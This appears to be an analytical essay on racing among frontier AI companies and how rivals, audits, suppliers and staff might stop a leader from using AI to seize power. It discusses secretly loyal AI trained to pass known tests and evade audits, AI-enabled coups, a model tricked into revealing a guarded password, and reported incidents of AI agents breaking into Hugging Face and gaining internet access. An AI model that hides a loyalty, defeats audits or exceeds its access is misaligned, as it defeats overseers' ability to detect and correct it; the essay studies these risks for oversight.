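None of these models gives an estimate of how many months a third company would take off the race. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a company gets all the benefit of its own early arrival and bears only part of the danger.

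| Race | Computing power spent on capability | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The row for three companies is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the other settings to match those figures. The model calculates how the other rows differ from this one.

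That difference comes from the smallest benefit for which a company will accept another month of delay. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in the hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, and shows that the reduction must be at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the part of the companies' total value that goes to the winner. *N* multiplies *r* because each company counts only 1/*N* of the danger it adds. *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from which a company could take the prize. With Gan's settings, a month of delay has to reduce the hazard by at least 0.050 with two companies, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

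The risk of catastrophe also depends on how decisive a lead is. In the model, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. If leads were half as decisive, a three-company race would have a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than a two-company race has with the original settings. If leads were twice as decisive, a three-company race would be as dangerous as a race between four or five companies is with those settings.

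Companies also undo some of the benefit of extra safety work. When Gan made all three use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they raised the share they used for capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell to about 54%, still far above the 6% under a common rule on speed.

Gan assumes that the number of companies does not change how dangerous the industry is at a given pace. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as the field grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rose with every company added. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by contrast, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and further ones make everyone less reckless. But Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all find, using different models, that a third company usually raises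 the risk of an accident.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

In Gan's model, each company chooses a pace once and keeps it. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, so competition can reward caution.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, but only when the better AI is beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

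Both companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the risk from racing is larger than the profit growth they give up. Suppose that racing would raise each company's profits by 20% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed. Keeping pace then costs them 10% a year in growth, so it is the better choice if racing carries a risk of more than about 10% a year.

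That alone doesn't make restraint stable, because each company might still gain by breaking away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, companies may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, restraint is stable, but the strategy in which both always race no longer is. Faster progress in safety and more patient companies also favour restraint.

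Restraint is harder to sustain when companies reveal new capabilities only at deployment, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a serious obstacle, since companies already differ by months in how long they hold models back. The need for visibility also reverses the advice one might take from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where companies act once and use information about rivals mainly to decide when to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies need that information to check that a rival is also showing restraint.

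*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, examines permanent stopping. It opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

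In the model, two such companies eventually stop if each can see at once that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster is certain, because a company that stops first falls behind a rival that hasn't noticed. They also keep racing if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection can even make things worse when trust is moderate, because it gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

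Both models contain only two companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about immediate, perfect observation extends to any number of companies, but they don't show how much a third would add to the problems of delay and distrust. A third company seems likely to make both problems worse, since there would be one more company to watch and one more that might never stop.

Competition could also reward safety, because customers may leave a supplier whose AI has broken into somebody's computers. Gan's model leaves this out, since its companies' objectives don't include income from customers. This probably makes them more reckless than real companies, at least while accidents are small enough for customers to react to.

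### People and language models in a race game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people behave as these models assume by having 341 people play a simple race game in pairs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and the data to compare people with language models.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points but may then lose everything. The chance of losing everything is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied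 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how often they chose it, although an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, had predicted a fall from 98% to 2%. People chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind in the race.

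These findings fit parts of both kinds of model. People in the game seem to answer carelessness with carelessness, as Armstrong and colleagues' race to the bottom requires, and caution with caution, as the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. But only the winner can suffer a setback in this game, so it doesn't test how people behave when one player's recklessness would ruin everyone.

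The language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model stayed within a fairly narrow range, but individual people varied from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe.

Only language models played races with more than two competitors, and the detailed results cover two small OpenAI models. Across all their decisions in races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 25% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84%. Both figures are higher than in the two-player game, but the comparison is rough because they cover whole races, while the two-player figures cover only the first five rounds. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily from three players to five. Pham and colleagues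 therefore do not attribute the pattern to the number of competitors.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. So there is almost no evidence on what changes when a third competitor joins, although there is some on how people treat a single rival.

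### The promises and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's explanation concerned what happens when one developer pauses to put safety measures in place. The usual worry, described in a report summarised by Fudan University, is that a company that stops while others continue falls behind without making the world much safer.

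Gan's model supports part of this reasoning. If one of three evenly matched companies slows down a little, its rivals do not change their pace. If it slows down a lot, they slow down too, but by less, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about promises like the one that Anthropic dropped. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution gives its competitors a reason to slow down too.

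OpenAI soon provided a small test. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then judged that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its own safety framework required a pause in that case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterward, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

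The pause is evidence against the bleakest models. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not deter companies from racing, but OpenAI slowed down within weeks of one. The company denied, however, that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to that disaster. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in the Chinese news outlet Yicai that investors were disappointed with its quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. The new monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

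But a two-week delay has very little effect on a company's chance of winning. With Gan's settings, falling half a month behind two evenly matched rivals lowers that chance from 33.3% to 32.5%. Astra was on the market by September 11, about five weeks after OpenAI announced its delay. Some of the online commenters Liu cites also pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly.

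Meta did not follow OpenAI's August pause. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. On this view, the pause was the wrong remedy because slowing OpenAI would not spread AI more widely.

In September the leaders' public positions changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI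 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No rival is known to have stopped training in response to either pause. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models. These releases suggest that any slowdown was small, though they don't rule one out, because the companies may have trained much of those models before September. The leaders' statements fit the situation in *Racing to Ruin*, in which each company would stop if the others did and none wants to go first. They also fit a more cynical reading, that companies facing regulation wanted to help write it.

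Even an agreement among all American companies might not slow them much. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over China's, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average. In Gan's model, the common rule would lengthen the race by 51 months. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the model's chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

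## How rival companies can stop a leader from seizing power

A rival company with equally good AI can hinder a leader who wants control. This is the main benefit of having rivals, and race models leave it out. The rival can examine his AI, publish what it finds, offer governments a substitute, hire people who quit his company, and push him to sell his best systems instead of keeping them to himself. All of this takes effort, and most of it needs somebody else's cooperation.

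### Testing a competitor's AI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind and urged AI companies to keep holding each other accountable.

Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but both found faults. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were easier to trick into bypassing their safeguards than o3 or o4-mini. In one test, Opus 4 revealed a password it had been told to guard, even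 though it had recognised the trick and worked out that it should return nothing.

These tests looked for ordinary misbehaviour and would probably have missed a secret loyalty. The testers could send questions and read the answers, but they could not see how the other company had trained its models. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team that could only query the model failed, while every team that had the training data succeeded. Forethought therefore recommends that companies give auditors the training data and access to the model's internals, and ideally the training code, its change history and activity logs.

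A rival has an advantage over a company's own safety team in testing the company's AI for secret loyalties, because the rival can keep its tests private. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson pointed out that people who secretly make an AI loyal to them can also train it to pass any test whose code they can read. Passing an unfamiliar test is much harder. A rival may also think of different tests. OpenAI noted that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing.

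Davidson expects that a secretly loyal AI could pass even private tests that it had never seen if the outside auditors were much less sophisticated than the company. The rivals in Kastner's scenario have this problem, because they are allowed to audit the leading company but have weaker AI. The leading company cannot solve the problem by auditing itself, because the AI that runs the audit may have the same secret loyalty. A rival as advanced as the leader has AI that is strong enough to run the audit and that the leader did not build.

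But a rival gets access only if the suspected company agrees. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access following a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Companies will be even less willing to show a competitor their training data and code, which could help it catch up. Forethought suggests that auditors could question an AI that has read the confidential files and cannot leak them. Somebody would then have to check that this AI was trustworthy.

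Later outside checks have required less trust between competitors. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Comparing models' responses can reveal odd behaviour, but it has the same weakness as the 2025 tests if a model is hiding something.

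METR, which does not compete with Anthropic, reviewed the company's own risk assessment in October 2025. That assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that misaligned AI would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. It covered AI that acts on its own, not AI that serves a chief executive. A neutral auditor like METR can get more access to a company's secrets than a rival can, but it has no frontier AI of its own. The auditor could get around this by using a rival's AI to examine the company's files.

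A plotter may still worry about being caught after an audit finds nothing. Davidson imagines someone discovering a better test five years later and running it on a stored copy of the model. To be safe, the plotter would have to lock away every copy and destroy the training records, which would look suspicious. If rivals have AI as good as the plotter's, their work on detection would produce that better test sooner. But the threat of later discovery does little to deter a plotter who expects to be in charge within months.

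### Making it public

Companies have a commercial reason to look hard for faults in their rivals and publish them, but that motive also makes their accusations easy to dismiss. When OpenAI announced a military contract in February 2026, it said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safety guardrails, which a reader could take as a warning or as advertising. A rival that alleged a secret loyalty would need evidence that outsiders could check, and then a board, a court or an army would have to act on it.

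A company can help stop a coup by speaking up early. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they already have the army's support. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to believe the claim and join them, which makes it true. A company that speaks up in the first hours could keep soldiers from expecting the plotters to win, but a careful report a month later would come too late.

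AI could make the plotters' announcement more convincing. Forethought describes an army whose officers all take advice from one AI system. Whoever secretly controls that system can have every copy recommend the coup at once. If half the officers used a rival's AI, they would get different advice. That protection disappears if the plotter can hack the rival's system, or if the rival decides it is safer to stay on good terms with the probable winner.

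### A second supplier

Armies depend on private companies for their weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no case in which an arms maker had used its own products to stage a coup. One reason he gives is that fighter planes need soldiers to operate them, and the army trains those soldiers and teaches them to respect the law. The other is that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to collude. Companies have occasionally arranged coups abroad, as an American fruit company did in the original "banana republic", but they worked through a local army.

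Advanced AI weakens both protections. Autonomous weapons don't need soldiers, and only one to three companies may be able to make the best AI. If one company's AI builds all of an army's systems, a secret loyalty could spread through the whole army.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies. Officials have to do this before the need arises. They also have to check that the companies really are independent, because three contractors provide little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their weapons.

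A more serious problem is that a plotter may need only about 10% of the forces. Davidson argues that this could be enough if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, because the loyal 10% could seize the key buildings and declare victory unopposed. The 10% figure is illustrative rather than measured, but Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

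On this argument, simply adding suppliers does not help much. If three companies have equal shares, each supplies 33% of the forces, and it takes at least eleven companies to bring each share below 10%. But Davidson also said that a coup would look much less certain to succeed if another company's AI controlled half the army. Both statements can be true because the result depends on what that half does.

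Governments would have to decide in advance how military AI should behave in a coup. An AI that used force whenever it thought it saw a coup might start a war by mistake, because AI usually knows less about the situation than a human officer and is easier to fool. Doing nothing therefore seems safer, but if every supplier's AI does nothing, a small force loyal to the coup's leader meets no resistance.

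Another approach is to use AI from more than one company in each system. Forethought suggests that AI from different companies could monitor each other wherever the stakes are high. If a drone could fire only when software from two companies authorized it, the loyal 10% could not use their drones alone. However, either company's software could also block a legitimate order.

According to Davidson, a company's general-purpose AI would probably help to design hundreds of specialised military systems rather than fly the drones itself. Davidson thinks a plotter might find it too hard to gain some control over enough of these systems without military reviewers noticing. A rival's AI would make this harder still, because the reviewers could use it to check the designs.

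### Staff who object

Hundreds of people help to develop a model such as GPT-5. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this makes it hard to tamper with a model on behalf of a small group, because somebody might notice and report it. Speaking up is less risky when a rival company is equally advanced, since a researcher who loses their job can do similar work there. If many people leave, the company also slows down and may fall behind.

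Staff who leave for a rival company can stop a leader's plan only if they find out about it and object to it, and if the company needs them. People who leave quietly may even help the plotter, because those who remain are less likely to object. Forethought therefore recommends secure ways to report wrongdoing and protection against retaliation.

Employees' option to leave can also protect a leader from oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within days. The episode shows that staff who support a leader can use another company's job offers against the board that is supposed to supervise him, though it does not show that Altman seeks power.

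Automation removes most of this check, perhaps before the last researcher leaves, because a secret side project would need only a small part of the company's computing power. Davidson estimates that 1% of it could do the work of a million very capable people. Forethought recommends keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could do everything, but the leader would have to accept the resulting delay.

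### Pressure to sell

A company with no competitors has less reason to share its best AI. Once rivals catch up, customers may leave if the company withholds it. This pressure may be one reason OpenAI delayed Astra for only a few weeks. Selling the AI widely makes the leader's access less exclusive, because legislators, auditors and other companies can use the same AI.

Competition for customers can help stop a leader from seizing power only if customers can switch, the leader cares about losing them, and the ability in question is one that companies are willing to sell. Forethought expects companies to keep advanced hacking and weapons design off the public market for safety reasons, and those are among the abilities a plotter would most want. It proposes giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and sharing AI that is good at political strategy with all parties.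 Competition alone won't bring about either arrangement.

Pressure to sell can make secret loyalties more dangerous. A plotter whose AI is secretly loyal to him wants governments and armies to adopt it, and Davidson agreed with his interviewer that he would probably release it faster than competitors released theirs. Customers who demand the newest system as soon as possible would be helping him. Quick release is therefore safer for systems that someone else has thoroughly audited.

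### When a head of state wants control

So far the plotter has been the head of an AI company, who has to overcome every rival company. A head of state could instead use AI from any company willing to supply it. Competition can make this easier, because a company that refuses may lose the contract to a rival without preventing the seizure of power.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how a government can respond to a company's refusal. One issue was autonomous weapons, which need no soldiers, though the dispute did not involve a coup. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The department wanted Anthropic to drop these limits, and months of negotiations failed.

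On February 27, the government moved to blacklist Anthropic. The Verge's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* reports that Altman announced that evening that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Defense Department. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. President Trump also banned its products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it.

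OpenAI presented its Pentagon agreement as a way to keep similar limits. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safeguards, and not on devices such as drones. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes". According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the ban on directing weapons covers only cases where law or policy requires human control, so it is narrower than Anthropic's. The public had to take the company's word for all of this, according to *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a critical article.

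Although OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble, it asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI also told officials Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. The government, which by then had another supplier, applied the label anyway.

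Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Under her ruling, the government may not punish a company for refusing its demands, but the department remained free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

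On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority also accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained AI might shut down during an operation.

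The case had not ended by late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

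Forethought had hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic did keep its limits, but the government went to another company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It was able to refuse partly because it had many other customers, and its quarterly revenue was well above OpenAI's. A company that depended on the army would have found refusing much harder.

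The number of suppliers affects the two kinds of plotter differently. Suppose, for example, that the companies supply equal shares of an army's AI, and that each has an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of agreeing to an improper request from the head of state.

| Suppliers | Share of the army's AI from each | Chance that at least one agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
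| 3 | 33% | 66% |
| 5 | 20% | 83% |

When more companies supply an army's AI, each company's leader controls a smaller part of the army, but the head of state has more companies to ask for help. The companies' decisions would affect one another. A company that has watched a competitor lose billions after refusing may be more willing to agree, while a public refusal may encourage others to refuse. If one company agrees, the head of state still needs enough of its AI in the army. He can arrange this by dropping the companies that refuse, which leaves the army with a single supplier.

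An elected government has good reason not to let a supplier decide when its weapons work. If a company can decide which military operations its AI will support, its chief executive has power over the army that no voter gave him. The appeals court's majority held that the President and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Anthropic's limits, unlike a secret loyalty, were at least written into a contract that officials could read and reject.

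Whatever the right limits are, companies have to insist on them before they deliver the systems. Davidson points out that once a government controls military robots that obey the head of state, nobody else can install different AI on them. A rival could have equally good AI and still have no way to use it against the head of state.

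## What is known about whether AI company leaders seek power

Companies and governments would more readily spend time and money on audits, second suppliers and protections for staff if they knew which leaders to worry about. But a leader who plans to take control has good reason to hide it, and one who would act only if an easy opportunity came up may not know this about himself. The evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of research on who gets powerful jobs and how power affects people, the rules on who can dismiss each company's head, and the leaders' own statements.

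Most of the people studied were students and ordinary managers, so the research cannot show what any particular head of an AI company is like. At most, it suggests how common power-seeking might be among people in such jobs.

### Character, selection and the effects of power

If the head of an AI company tries to take over a country, he may have wanted control since his youth, the way people come to run AI companies may favour those who want control, or years of running one may have changed him. The attempt alone would not show which explanation is right, but they have different consequences.

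If a leader seeks power because of his individual character, replacing him solves the problem. If AI companies tend to select people who seek power, his successor may be no better, and the heads of rival companies are also more likely to seek power, since they reached their positions in much the same way. If having power changes people, choosing leaders carefully protects a company only for a while, and a leader who was restrained when the companies were evenly matched may not stay restrained once his company pulls ahead.

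To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure people's personalities before they gain power and then follow them for years. But according to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness at work, most studies survey people only once and rely on what they report about themselves.

### Do ruthless people get more power?

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They fear that such a person with access to transformative AI could cause even worse ones. They also believe that malevolent people often rise to power.

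The history of dictators is poor evidence of how common terrible people are among leaders in general. Terrible people were behind many of the worst catastrophes, but estimating how common they are requires samples of leaders that weren't chosen by outcome.

Psychologists have studied leadership and narcissism, an inflated sense of self-importance that falls short of a clinical disorder, in many samples. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined 18 of them, with 3,131 people in all, and found that more narcissistic people were more likely to be seen as leaders. The correlation was weak, at 0.16 after correction for measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with above-average narcissism has about a 55% chance of an above-average leadership rating.

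Most of these samples consisted of undergraduates, often in group discussions where nobody was in charge at the start. Among working adults, the correlation was 0.12. It was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, though the difference could be due to chance.

Grijalva and colleagues conclude that extraversion explains the whole link between narcissism and becoming a leader. Narcissism has a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, which has a correlation of 0.33 with becoming a leader. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader. Groups therefore seem to pick outgoing people, some of whom happen to be narcissists. This is only mildly reassuring, because leaders picked this way will still be a little more narcissistic than average.

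Results for psychopathic tendencies, such as boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy, are similar. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between these tendencies and becoming a leader. The link appeared in men but hardly at all in women. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* found a link with the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders.

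Credé, one of the researchers, told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths. But his co-authors Landay and Harms wrote in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that organisations were failing to screen out men with these tendencies.

The best evidence on whether personality affects who gains power comes from two studies that measured personality before power. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) contacted 457 people about 14 years after they had taken a personality test at university and asked how much power they had at work. In a second study of 214 people, coworkers also rated each person's power.

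Disagreeable people, those who tended to be selfish, combative and manipulative, had no more power than others. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the link between disagreeableness and power was 0.045 in the first study and 0.020 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. For extraversion, it was about 0.25 in both. In the second study, disagreeable people intimidated others, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous, which went with having less. These two effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why disagreeable people had no advantage overall.

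Anderson and colleagues point out that disagreeable people gained power in organisations about as often as agreeable people did.

### Why founders may be different

A weak correlation can matter more at the extremes, and heads of AI companies are extreme cases. If getting such a job takes one-in-a-million success, and the correlation of 0.16 with narcissism holds at that level, about 19% of these leaders would be among the most narcissistic 5% of the population. With a correlation of 0.045, as for disagreeableness in Anderson's first study, the figure would be about 8%. Nobody has tested whether the correlations hold at that level. Landay and colleagues found that the relationships with psychopathic tendencies were slightly curved, which is a reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation.

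Founders also skip the process these studies measured, because no group of colleagues promotes them. They create the job themselves and then persuade investors and researchers to support them. Anderson's first study left out anyone who was self-employed or worked in an organisation with fewer than five people, which would exclude founders in a company's early months. Neither study tested whether disagreeable people are better at keeping power once they have it.

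Beliefs about AGI may also affect who ends up leading AGI companies. People who expect AGI to decide the future, and who think it matters greatly who builds it, have an unusually strong reason to start such a company. Some mainly want to keep the technology away from somebody worse, others may want control for themselves, and the same person may want both. People who think nobody should build AGI mostly don't try to lead these companies. None of the personality studies can measure this effect, because ordinary firms don't offer their managers a chance at lasting control over a country.

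Finally, these traits are not the same as power-seeking. A warm, modest leader who would take control for the good of all would score low on narcissism and psychopathy, while an arrogant, unpleasant one may hold back from taking control.

### What power does to people

Anderson and colleagues suggest that having power may cause powerful people to behave badly, and cite earlier work in which power made people more disagreeable. If so, a leader who bullies people may have behaved no worse than his classmates when he was twenty.

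Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested the effect of power in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Participants acting as leaders decided how much money they and their followers received, and could take more for themselves by leaving the group as a whole with less. The experimenters varied how many followers each leader had and how much freedom each had to decide. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more freedom. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

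This design rules out selection, because the experimenters decided who got more power. It doesn't fully separate a change in character from a change in opportunity, since someone who takes the money as soon as he can may have been willing to take it all along. What happened to the honest participants is better evidence that power changes people, but they were playing for modest sums in a laboratory, which is very different from spending ten years at the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

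Character still seems to affect how people use power. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a pair of meta-analyses from Virginia Tech, reports a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, across 24 samples and 5,498 people. That is far stronger than the link between narcissism and becoming a leader, so narcissism may have little effect on who becomes a leader but much more on how leaders behave. But if these samples measured narcissism and destructive leadership at the same time, as most research in the field does, part of the correlation could come from power making people more narcissistic.

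Character and power may also reinforce each other. PsyPost (2023) describes a study of middle managers in Germany in which teams performed worse under leaders who were both powerful and psychopathic. But the managers chose who would rate them, and the study could not establish cause and effect.

*Personality and leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) found that honesty and humility predict how effective leaders are, even after allowing for the five standard personality traits. A board that wants results therefore has a reason to prefer honest and humble leaders, but founders usually choose their first board rather than being chosen by it.

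### Who can remove each leader

Outsiders can't observe a leader's intentions, but they can find out who has the formal power to dismiss him.

| Company | Head | Who could remove him |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board; an independent trust elects most of its members |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board; a nonprofit foundation appoints its members |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | The board; two founders who don't run the company hold just over half the votes |
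| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody can outvote him |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody can outvote him |

Anthropic described its voting rules in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It completed the sale in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a majority of the seven can't agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. A chief executive who is one of the seven therefore needs the support of at least three others to decide how the share votes. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, has no say over the share, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven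 founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

This arrangement separates control from wealth. Based on Lichtenberg's share counts, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has promised to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. The special share lapses only after the number of them still in the group has been below three for 90 days. Google, a direct competitor, also owns part of Anthropic, but it can't use the shares it holds as a business partner to restrain Anthropic's leaders, because those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

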